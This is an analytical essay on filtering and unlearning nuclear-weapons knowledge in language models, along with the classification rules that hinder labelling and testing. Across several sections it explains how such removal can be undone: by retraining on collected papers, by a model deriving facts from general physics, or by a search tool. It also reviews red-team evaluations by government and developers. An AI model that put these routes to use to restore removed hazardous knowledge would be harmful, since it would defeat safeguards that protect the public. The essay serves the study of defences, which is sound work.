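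| Progress in AI | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Implied share of attempts that stay secret | Chance of at least one | Chance with large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | about a third | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | about half | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative | 0.40 | about four-fifths | 33% | 32% |

The headline figures understate the difference between the scenarios. The calculation fixes the number of attempts and always leaves at least a 10% chance of detection, so the chance of an undetected programme could never exceed 36%. The share of attempts that stay secret more than doubles, from a third to four-fifths. When Allison and Herzog also assume that better odds lead more states to try, the chance of an undetected programme under transformative AI rises from 33% to 76%.

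They describe the model as a way to structure thinking rather than a forecast, and its crucial input is a guess. In the transformative scenario, tools for secret programmes double in power every seven months, a rate taken from frontier AI in 2025. That rate reasonably describes AI, but nobody has shown that enrichment or weapons engineering improves nearly as fast. They cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, and reply that AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who can use it. The model still caps how far the tools can improve, because materials and physics impose limits.

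Their policy advice gives removal some indirect support. If AI progresses moderately, they rely mainly on better detection, which AI can improve by analysing satellite images and trade records. If it progresses very rapidly, they expect detection to fall behind and see more promise in reducing states' reasons to want a bomb or in controlling technology, including through "model-weight constraints". They do not say whether these should include filtering. They also argue that companies train models to be good at science in general for commercial reasons, and that this also gives the models skills useful for weapons. If so, restricting who can obtain the weights of the most capable models would be more effective than deleting nuclear documents from their training data.

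### Novices, groups and states

Removing nuclear weapons knowledge from a model makes almost no difference to the danger from novices. A person working alone cannot realistically get fissile material and lacks the practical skills to use it. Even if a model doubled such a person's chance of building a device, the overall risk would stay close to zero. Filtering nuclear text mainly to stop lone amateurs therefore duplicates the protection that guards and locked vaults already provide.

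An organised group is a harder case because it might one day get material through theft, a sympathetic official or a collapsing state. It would then need expertise quickly, and removing that knowledge from models could reduce its chance of success, though probably only modestly. That benefit is worth something if a filter is cheap, but it would not justify diverting money or attention from securing the material, which protects against every group regardless of what software it uses.

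Neither material nor knowledge is a decisive obstacle for states. A government with a strong engineering base can make its own material and train its own experts, so removing weapons knowledge from a model would barely slow it. A government with money and determination but few experienced engineers has the most to gain from ongoing technical advice from a model, and delaying it by even a year or two could give inspectors and diplomats time to act. But much of the advice it would need concerns machinery, metals and industrial management, which a filter for nuclear weapons content would leave in the model.

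## Whether removal works when the subject rests on open physics

No published experiment appears to have removed nuclear weapons content specifically from a language model and measured what the model lost. Researchers have tested removal on biology, medicine, computer security and viral proteins, often with good results. Those results may not carry over, because nuclear weapons knowledge is harder to separate from the science around it. Reactors, radiation therapy and stars obey the same physics as bombs, and the people who study them use much of the same vocabulary and many of the same computing methods. A model that is good at that physics might also be able to work out some of what its developer removed.

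### What Anthropic's CBRN result measured

The nearest test is the filter that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic, whose targets included nuclear weapons. With filtering, the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge because they count only accuracy above chance. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. The unfiltered model beat that by 8.7 percentage points and the filtered model by 5.8, which is a reduction of one-third.

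Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when the model knew little to begin with. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, filtering reduced the answers it knew from about 12 in 100 to about 8. The 33% reduction is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and scores within those margins give reductions from 25% to 41%.

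None of the questions was about nuclear weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry, with no nuclear or radiological category. The score therefore doesn't directly measure nuclear knowledge. The tests of harmless abilities had no separate physics component, and their mathematics results were too noisy to show whether the filter had done any damage.

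Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on artificial documents. A large Claude model with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that a classifier catches everything harmful and flags nothing else. It was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so they combined it with a smaller classifier in a two-step filter. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer without security clearances would probably have to test a nuclear classifier on artificial documents too, and could be misled in the same way.

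### What filtering has achieved in biology and medicine

The largest of the open experiments is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter deleted about 8% of the documents in the main training collection. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers also used a version that excluded any question other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder format, in which the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no damage to unrelated abilities.

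The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on biology papers. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (words or parts of words).

That is much better than any earlier defence, but overcoming it would not cost an attacker much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think finding good text may be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

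A filter for nuclear weapons knowledge mainly removes public documents, which an attacker can collect too. Collecting them would still take expertise, because the useful ones are scattered through a large literature, but it would not require access to classified data. Classified design data would be extremely hard for an attacker to collect, but an unfiltered model probably never had it, so the filter probably has none to remove.

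A filter that deletes whole documents also misses short harmful passages in otherwise harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from snippets in English web pages. They therefore hid individual words instead of deleting documents, aiming to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology.

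At the largest model size, hiding words produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford tested separately how much retraining an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, which the 7,000-fold figure does not measure. They retrained each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one. The model with hidden words needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

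Hiding individual words works only if the classifier can tell what they mean in context. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. Nuclear physics has many such words. A "core" can be part of a reactor, a star or a bomb, and "yield" is a term in chemistry and farming as well as in weapons testing. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the rate of wrong labels made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by hiding more words, but that made the model worse at everything.

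### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Another method, selective gradient masking, is less affected by wrong labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and set out to remove biology, which made up about 4% of the text. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only that part, and set its weights to zero at the end of training. At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text. The method slowed training by 5% or 6%.

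A second experiment suggests why this might interest a developer who cannot recognise every dangerous document. The researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish even though some of it was unlabelled. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish still went into the reserved part. When up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the finished model retained no more than if it had been trained on 2% of that unlabelled text.

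Spanish is easy to tell from English, however, whereas an article about weapons physics resembles one about reactors. Because unlabelled text goes to the reserved part when it resembles the labelled text, that part might also absorb a good deal of reactor physics, which would disappear from the model along with the weapons material. Shilov and colleagues also caution that their models were far smaller than commercial ones, and too small for tests of dangerous abilities to mean much.

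### Why the measures of durability disagree

Estimates of how much text it takes to restore the missing knowledge vary enormously.

| Experiment | Subject removed | Model parameters | Text on the subject needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filter | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, narrow filter | Biology | 254 million | 85 million tokens |
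| Shilov and colleagues, gradient masking | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter with active suppression | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter alone | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.1 million tokens |

The bottom row is roughly 75,000 words, the length of a novel. When Glarou and Jaggi applied active suppression after every 50 ordinary training steps, the requirement rose, but only to about 20 novels.

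The researchers disagree partly because they used different tests of whether knowledge had been restored. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biology. The others measured how well it predicted text on the subject, which can improve partly because the model picks up the style of medical papers. A model may therefore pass the prediction test before it has learned much medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the suppressed model passed the prediction test long before retraining ended, but at the end it was still worse than the filtered model on medical questions.

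How well a model predicts text about nuclear weapons is an especially poor measure of whether removal worked. A few correct findings might be enough for an attacker, even if the model doesn't sound like a weapons report, and they would barely change a prediction score averaged over millions of words.

### The nearest thing to a physics experiment

In an appendix to the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues describe using their own unlearning method to try to make Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, forget school and college physics. The text to be forgotten came from openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level. They ran the same experiment on law and economics, and checked each time whether the model retained a closely related subject.

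| Subject removed | Score before and after | Related subject | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |

Removal was cleaner for physics than for either of the other subjects. The physics score fell to the level of guessing, while the mathematics score hardly changed. This might encourage someone who wants to remove nuclear knowledge.

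There are several reasons not to rely on it. Zephyr-7B knew little of either subject to begin with, so it had little mathematical knowledge to lose. The researchers had removed most equations and exercises from the textbooks, and physicists use those to derive one result from another. The test was multiple-choice, so it did not show whether the model could still work through a problem. When the researchers used the same method to remove knowledge of computer security from a related model, further training brought that knowledge back.

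The experiment also removed far more than any developer would want to, since a model that fails high-school physics is no use to a reactor engineer. A developer would need to delete only the weapons physics, which is much harder than deleting the whole subject. Even in chemistry, Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefit of removing hazardous knowledge would outweigh the loss of general ability, so they did not try to remove it.

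### Forgetting a fact and losing the ability to derive it

Someone who has forgotten the formula for the volume of a sphere can still derive it with calculus. A model that has lost a fact may also be able to derive it from what it retains, and most tests of unlearning do not measure this.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) precisely defines the difference between deep and superficial unlearning. Let *K* be the set of facts stored in a model, *U* the facts that unlearning removes, and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. Unlearning a fact *k* is deep only if nobody could deduce *k* from the remaining facts, *K* minus *U*, using the rules in *R*. If *k* is gone but still deducible, the unlearning is superficial. For example, if a developer deletes the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother, but the model still contains the facts that Anna is Ben's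 mother and Ben is Clara's father, the deleted fact is easy to deduce.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping the chains of reasoning that lead back to a deleted fact, then looking for the smallest set of supporting facts whose removal would break every chain. In the family example, the developer could delete either of the two remaining facts and lose very little.

The same remedy could ruin a model's knowledge of physics. The rules in *R* include algebra, calculus and numerical simulation, which no developer would remove. Many results can also be derived in more than one way, so blocking every derivation means deleting more. The only way to fully remove a result that follows from basic laws may be to delete the laws themselves, which would leave the model knowing no physics.

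Deleting measured results could have a lasting effect, because a model may be unable to calculate a complicated material's behaviour accurately enough to replace them. However, civilian engineers need many of these results.

Maiwald and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much a filtered model can infer. They trained models on protein sequences, leaving out every protein labelled as viral, and tested how well these and unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved considerably, and the filtered ones improved 36% as much. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, but the larger filtered models were evidently learning something about viruses from the proteins of other organisms.

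The filter also did less harm to predictions of whether a mutation would make a viral protein unstable than to predictions of how it would affect the protein's function or the virus's ability to grow. A likely reason is that stability depends on rules that apply to all proteins, while function and growth depend more on facts about viruses. Much of nuclear physics is like protein stability, since its rules also govern things a developer would leave in the training data.

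Maiwald and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both report the more hopeful finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. In the protein experiment, the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. An attacker who can get only the filtered model cares about what that model can do, however far it lags behind the unfiltered one.

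None of the open filtering experiments used a model that reasons well. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, used the largest models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to hold a conversation. The strongest models of late 2026 produce new proofs in research mathematics, which requires long chains of the kind of deduction that filtering does not remove. Such a model would probably recover more of the deleted physics than a small one, though how much more is unknown.

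Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility that filtering might become more effective up to a certain model size and then less effective, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They still think filtering would be worth doing, because a model that has to work out a missing subject must write down a lot of reasoning, which gives a classifier more chances to detect this. Like Roger's similar argument, this one applies only to hosted models.

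Unlearning researchers have begun to treat a model's written reasoning as a place where deleted knowledge can reappear. *REDaCT* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer, counts deletion as successful only if the information is absent from both the reasoning and the answer, including in any form that would let someone reconstruct it. This standard is sensible for a private fact about a person, but for a result in physics it could mean stopping the model partway through an ordinary calculation.

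Strong reasoning also has limits. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment reached a credible design from open literature, but it took them three years. A model might be much faster, but without measurements to check its calculations against, neither the model nor its user could identify which calculations were wrong.

Researchers could test this with harmless subjects. They could filter a branch of physics that follows from general principles out of a strong reasoning model's training data, then see how much of it the model could still work out. They could do the same with a subject that depends mostly on measurement. Rathi and Radford complain that current tests mostly measure whether a model has lost knowledge, not whether it has lost an ability. This experiment would measure the ability, but training a large reasoning model from scratch would be expensive.

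### What a search tool restores

A model with web search can look up a deleted fact, if someone has published it, instead of deriving it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstract, but with it, both they and the unfiltered models did well.

Another defence, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It uses further training to scramble a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models trained this way often failed to answer even when the text they were given contained the answer. But no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text, and an attacker with the weights could do both.

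Search is a more serious problem for a nuclear filter than for most others, because the filter mainly removes public documents and a model with search can retrieve them. The developer of a hosted model could block certain sites or run a classifier on the pages the model fetches. But someone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine, or to a folder of reports collected in advance. A government that wanted to keep its interest secret might prefer the folder.

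O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can use a search tool doesn't need the model to use it for them. This is true of a simple question with a clear answer, but it is less convincing when the useful facts are scattered through thousands of documents, because a model can read them far faster than a person and explain how they fit together.

A filter might still make the search harder. A model that has never encountered a subject may not know which terms to search for or which of two conflicting reports to trust. This would slow down a novice, who doesn't know these things either. It would matter less to a trained physicist, and a capable model could probably learn most of what it lacks by following references from one document to the next. O'Brien and colleagues did not test any of this, because they gave the model the right abstract each time.

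### Narrow filters, broad filters and the people who need the science

Any damage from removal falls mostly on neighbouring subjects, and a general test can easily miss it. After Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B, its average score across 57 school, college and professional subjects fell only from 58.5% to 57%. Its college biology score barely changed, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, no better than guessing, even though the questions were introductory. In a larger model, the score for general knowledge of computer security fell from 84% to 46%.

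Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. Many large models consist partly of "experts", sections of the network that handle different inputs. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then remove those experts. Besides the target, the model again loses mainly knowledge of adjacent subjects, which for nuclear weapons would be reactor physics, nuclear fuel, radiation protection and arms control.

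A developer has to decide how many of these neighbouring subjects to remove. A narrow filter would delete text about weapons, and a broad one would also delete most of nuclear science. Shilov and colleagues compared narrow and broad filters for biology on Wikipedia. The narrow filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because they often contain some biology.

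The broad filter removed more of the model's biology knowledge than the narrow filter did, but its effect was only slightly harder to undo. An attacker needed 350 steps of retraining to restore the missing knowledge, 8% more than the 325 needed with the narrow filter. The broad filter also removed much of the model's knowledge of three other subjects. If nuclear science behaved similarly, a broad filter would sacrifice too much other knowledge for little added protection. The protection might be even weaker, because a model could still rebuild some of the missing material from general physics, which even a broad nuclear filter would leave in.

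The narrow filter would also delete some harmless documents, because classifiers make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the harmful documents only at a setting where 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. A classifier is most likely to wrongly flag documents that resemble its target, so the harmless nuclear papers it deleted would tend to be the ones closest to weapons work.

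Arms-control inspectors would probably suffer most, because even a perfect narrow filter would remove some of what they use. A model without this material might also falsely reassure an inspector by describing a suspicious piece of equipment as ordinary, because it had never read about the equipment's use in weapons.

Reactor engineers would lose little from an accurate narrow filter but a great deal from a broad one. To prevent accidents, they have to understand chain reactions in detail and know how materials behave under intense radiation. Some of the papers they depend on came from weapons laboratories, and a classifier might flag those because of their origin or vocabulary. The damage could also be hard to notice, because an engineer can see when a model refuses to answer but may not recognize a wrong answer caused by gaps in its training.

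The work of doctors and medical physicists is further from weapons, so a narrow filter should hardly affect them. A broad filter could remove material on how reactors produce medical isotopes, how to calculate a radiation dose and how to shield a treatment room.

Teachers would have trouble with either filter. A course on the Cold War has to explain what the two sides were building and why some weapons frightened governments more than others. Introductory physics courses often use the bomb to explain fission. These lessons contain little technical detail, but they use the words a keyword list would flag, so a narrow filter would need a good classifier to avoid removing them.

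Roger's idea of a fuller model for selected users would reduce these drawbacks, and two of the experiments suggest how to make one. Selective gradient masking produces both a complete model and a reduced one from a single training run, because the developer can keep a copy from before the reserved part is set to zero. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could start from a filtered model and add the missing subject back with fairly little extra training.

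O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that may suit nuclear work better. Since a filtered model can use documents that were not in its training data, a developer could keep the sensitive ones in a separate database and let only trusted users connect to it. An inspectorate or a reactor company could even hold the database, and there would be no complete model for anyone to steal. This might not work well enough. Answering a multiple-choice question from one short abstract is much easier than advising an inspector from many technical reports, and a model that was not trained on the subject might misinterpret them.

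## Who can define and test removal when the facts are secret

To build a precise filter for nuclear weapons knowledge, a developer needs examples of public text that is both accurate and dangerous. The people best able to pick out such text work for governments, and US rules forbid them from telling anyone without a clearance which public statements are true. The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge tests of what a model knows.

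### Why officials cannot label the examples

The DOE's "no comment" policy includes a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that people with access to Restricted Data must not "confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy when they find it in the open literature. They must stay silent even if they only suspect that the information is secret. Leaked facts usually circulate among guesses and mistakes, and an expert who confirms a leaked fact saves an adversary the trouble of checking it.

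The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would help someone without a clearance locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Reading a document does not by itself count as a comment. Staff may also save and share unmarked public documents, and collect them on subjects such as nuclear weapons or uranium centrifuges, but they must not limit a collection to documents that contain classified information, or annotate a document to show which part is classified or accurate.

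A developer would need help with those two tasks, because a forget set for unlearning is a collection limited to dangerous text, and labeling a training example means annotating it. An NNSA physicist could give Anthropic a long reading list on nuclear weapons but could not mark the few items that matter.

A cleared team could label documents in a secure building, but the labelled documents would then be secret. A classifier trained on them would probably be secret too, because the regulations define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If so, the developer could not run it on the ordinary servers that hold its training text.

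Official markings can't replace expert labels. The National Archives has released historical documents that still carry secrecy stamps, with no sign that anyone declassified them, while some unmarked documents contain real secrets. A filter based on stamps would delete a lot of harmless history and miss some of the most sensitive pages.

### How a precise filter could give secrets away

Even if officials could label the examples, an accurate filter would be dangerous to share. Many developers start from public web pages, so anyone who saw a list of the deleted pages could look up the originals. If a developer released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, an outsider without the list might still infer what was removed by asking both the same questions and noting where only the filtered one did badly.

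As an invented example, suppose a collection contains 1 million documents on nuclear subjects, of which 100 contain secrets. A perfect filter would flag only those 100. Officials could disguise them by adding 9,900 harmless documents to the list, so that each flagged document had only a 1 in 100 chance of containing a secret. But a document chosen at random from the whole collection would have a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the padded list would still make an adversary's search 100 times easier.

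DOE employees face the same problem in conversation. An employee who answers most questions but says "no comment" to one reveals something about that one. The DOE bulletin therefore suggests declining to comment on a whole type of information, such as weapon yields. Developers can do the same by filtering out a whole topic, which reveals little because everyone already knows the topic is sensitive. Secrecy therefore gives developers a reason to use a rough topic filter.

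The labelling problem has a few workarounds, all with drawbacks. The NNSA wrote its risk indicators for Anthropic at a level the company could see, but they describe worrying conversations and would be less useful for sorting documents. Someone who submits a document to the DOE for review may learn the result, but this suits an author with one manuscript better than a company with a million pages written by other people. The department can also make exceptions to its silence for safety, public health or "other concerns", which could conceivably include AI. It would then have to decide that a better filter was worth the risk of confirming a secret. Chinese developers of open-weight models would probably not get the same help.

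### What the tests have covered

Testers have an easier task than people who build filters because they can keep their questions secret. Axios reported in November 2024 that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and that a pilot programme covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet would run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The setting matters because a specialist's questions can reveal secrets. If a weapons designer kept asking an ordinary chatbot about one detail, the company could tell from its records that the designer thought it important.

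Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it said it was still working with the NNSA on these evaluations.

Less is public about other government work. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements for the US AI Safety Institute to test their models for national security risks before release. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) mentions earlier projects with OpenAI that assessed the reasoning abilities of the company's models. More of this work may now be happening in secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August 2026.

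In contrast, OpenAI's 2024 test of o1 used no classified information, and OpenAI published the results. A senior member of its national security team found the nine specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in industry and government. Before talking to the model, they studied OpenAI's four risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, most of them relevant to nonproliferation.

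OpenAI sent a conversation to additional specialists only if the first specialist rated it high or above, a design flaw that made the results look more reassuring. The additional specialists lowered the ratings of all four conversations they reviewed, but nobody rechecked the other 38, so a dangerous conversation that the first specialist underrated would have kept its rating. OpenAI could have corrected for this by having the additional specialists also review a random sample of those 38.

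The no-comment policy may also affect this kind of test. If a specialist still held a clearance, calling an answer dangerous could come close to confirming that it was accurate, so a careful specialist might give a vague reason or a lower rating. OpenAI does not report how it handled this problem, which would arise in any unclassified test that relied on people who know the secrets.

### What outsiders can learn from a secret result

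When test results stay classified, outsiders can still learn who did the testing, which models they tested and what the developer did next. Anthropic continued to release models after the NNSA's tests, which suggests that neither organization found a problem it considered unmanageable. The two later built a classifier, but the public record doesn't show whether they did so because the testers had found something worrying or as a precaution against future models.

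Outsiders cannot learn whether Claude revealed anything secret, how hard the testers tried, or whether its answers were better than a textbook's, all of which they would need to know to judge whether removal is worthwhile. Sceptics would be wrong about what is in the training text if Claude repeated classified design data, but right if it gave only textbook physics. In the second case, the NNSA would know the sceptics were right but could not tell them.

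The NNSA cannot easily solve this by publishing only its good results. If it announced that four models contained no secrets and said nothing about a fifth, people would infer that the fifth did contain secrets, and some would start questioning it to get them out. It is safer for the agency to say nothing about any of the models.

An independent committee with security clearances could examine the NNSA's tests. The National Academies committee on nuclear terrorism examined classified evidence and still published its conclusions. The new committee might report how many specialists took part, whether they had enough time, and whether they compared the model with other sources, without revealing the model's answers. To assess removal, it would also want the NNSA to put the same secret questions to filtered and unfiltered versions of one model. Public tests cannot replace this comparison, partly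 because WMDP, the usual stand-in, has no nuclear questions.

Some evidence comes from outside safety testing. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US weapons laboratories, said that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). He attributed this to their lack of access to the laboratories' specialised data. This modestly supports the sceptics' view that the main secrets are not in commercial models. The support is limited because Rajamanickam was leading a project to build an alternative, and the missing data may include plenty of technical material unrelated to weapon design.

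### Models inside the weapons laboratories

The laboratories want models that can work with their secret data, which would undermine the sceptics' central premise. How far depends on whether a model is given the data in a prompt or trained on it. Putting a classified report in a trained model's prompt doesn't change the weights, so deleting the conversation and its records removes the report. Training the model on the report may store the report's contents in the weights.

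The government already uses commercial models in the first way. In August 2025, Los Alamos announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three weapons laboratories share. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages. The weights had arrived that May in locked metal briefcases, with an OpenAI representative and armed guards, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted by van der Weij. Anthropic has introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, another of the three laboratories.

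The Pentagon uses commercial models on classified systems too. It had reached agreements with seven technology companies by May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). It is phasing out Anthropic's models because the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work on Claude to other companies' models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

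Training on secrets would be a much bigger step. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting generative AI companies do this. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try the process first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The report's examples of secret data were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapon designs.

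The NNSA's plans bear more directly on nuclear weapons. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in one of its programmes, said in 2025 that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore had by then built a prototype called Chandler. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data, and software repeatedly averaged the three sets of weights into one, so the laboratories never shared their data. Sandia has not said whether the prototype learned from classified data.

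The NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas on how to develop AI in classified settings and prepare training data, partly to speed up nuclear weapons development. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret Restricted Data. The system will support the agency's part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI. Seven of the programme's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, and one plan is to have AI search decades of records from classified experiments and weapons tests, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

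A model trained on those records could contain the results of real nuclear tests, which reasoning from public physics could not reliably reproduce. A model that only searched the records would not necessarily retain them.

### Separate models or deletion

Anyone who trains a model on secrets has to treat its weights as secret too. Models memorise some of their training text, and a user may be able to extract it with the right questions. Engineers can't black out the sensitive parts of a set of weights the way officials can with a report before releasing it. Someone who stole the weights might also obtain secrets that would otherwise have taken many separate thefts to collect.

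Secrets could also leak between authorised users. Intelligence agencies and the military normally limit each secret to people who need it for their work, but a shared model might reveal it to any user who asks. Experts quoted by MIT Technology Review considered this a harder problem than leaks to the public internet, according to a summary by daily.dev. They warned that a model might reveal an operative's identity to the wrong part of the military. A weapons laboratory would have a similar problem with staff who need to know about one component but not another.

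There are two ways to keep such secrets out of public models. The government can keep a separate model that never leaves its secure computers, or a company can train one model on everything and delete the secrets before wider release. The Pentagon has chosen the first approach and would have separate military versions, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The public version would never be trained on the secret data.

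Keeping nuclear secrets separate from a model is much safer than trying to remove them from its weights. In Roger and Deeb's tests, unlearning left most of the information in the weights. Only cleared specialists could check whether a nuclear secret was gone. Shilov and colleagues' method puts knowledge in a removable section of the network, but a single secret that survived the removal might be enough to do harm.

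But separation has drawbacks. The government must repeat the secret training whenever it wants to use a better commercial model, which may be every few months. Michael wants the Pentagon to use several companies' models so that it never depends on one. If the Pentagon trained them all on the same secrets, it would have several sets of weights to guard. A dispute like the one with Anthropic would also become harder to settle, because the weights would contain both the company's trade secrets and the government's secrets, and neither side could simply hand them over.

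Feedback is a less obvious way that secrets could leak. OpenAI describes a collaboration in which scientists test its models on problems from their own fields, evaluate the answers and give structured feedback for future systems. This is an excellent way to improve a model on most subjects. But if a weapons physicist marked an answer as correct and a company trained on that judgement, the public model could learn which of several published claims was true. The laboratories would have to keep classified feedback out of commercial training as carefully as classified documents.

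Knowledge in data that a government already controls is clearly worth keeping out of public weights. These documents are also easier to label than a leaked page in a public web crawl, because they sit in secure archives and their owners already know they are secret.

### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Princeton University researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a chatbot's answer could legally be a nuclear secret even if the model learned only from public text. They point out that the born-secret doctrine applies however the information comes into being. A language model can combine public facts roughly as Morland did for *The Progressive*, but much faster.

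DOE rules support their reading, since an official may classify a large collection of unclassified items if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a product that searches large amounts of online text and writes detailed reports with citations. If a user asked such a product for the most reliable public sources on weapon design, its report could be more sensitive than any page it cited.

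Zhang and Henderson also suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. They say that if a developer hosts the model and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would count. Open-weight developers would therefore face the most legal risk.

To convict someone of communicating Restricted Data, prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe someone would use the data to do so. No AI company intends such injury. But Zhang and Henderson think the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" once he thought the information was harmful. They suggest prosecutors could also quote an AI company's own warnings about nuclear risk. The Attorney General can ask a court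 to stop a violation before it happens, so the law could affect a model's release even without a prosecution.

The objections are substantial. The *Progressive* ruling was a preliminary order by one judge that does not bind other courts, and whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled. Since officials must consider what is already widely known, a model that only repeated a famous account of the hydrogen bomb would be a poor test case. Private information also requires a written decision from the Energy Secretary or the deputy, which is hardly practical for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

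Free speech is the other main objection. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, but probably not the model's weights. They also think that government limits on publishing weights would be a prior restraint, an order blocking publication in advance, which US courts are reluctant to allow. Even so, they see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying some AI research. A court might therefore find it easier to restrict a model's release than to punish a particular answer, though neither would be simple.

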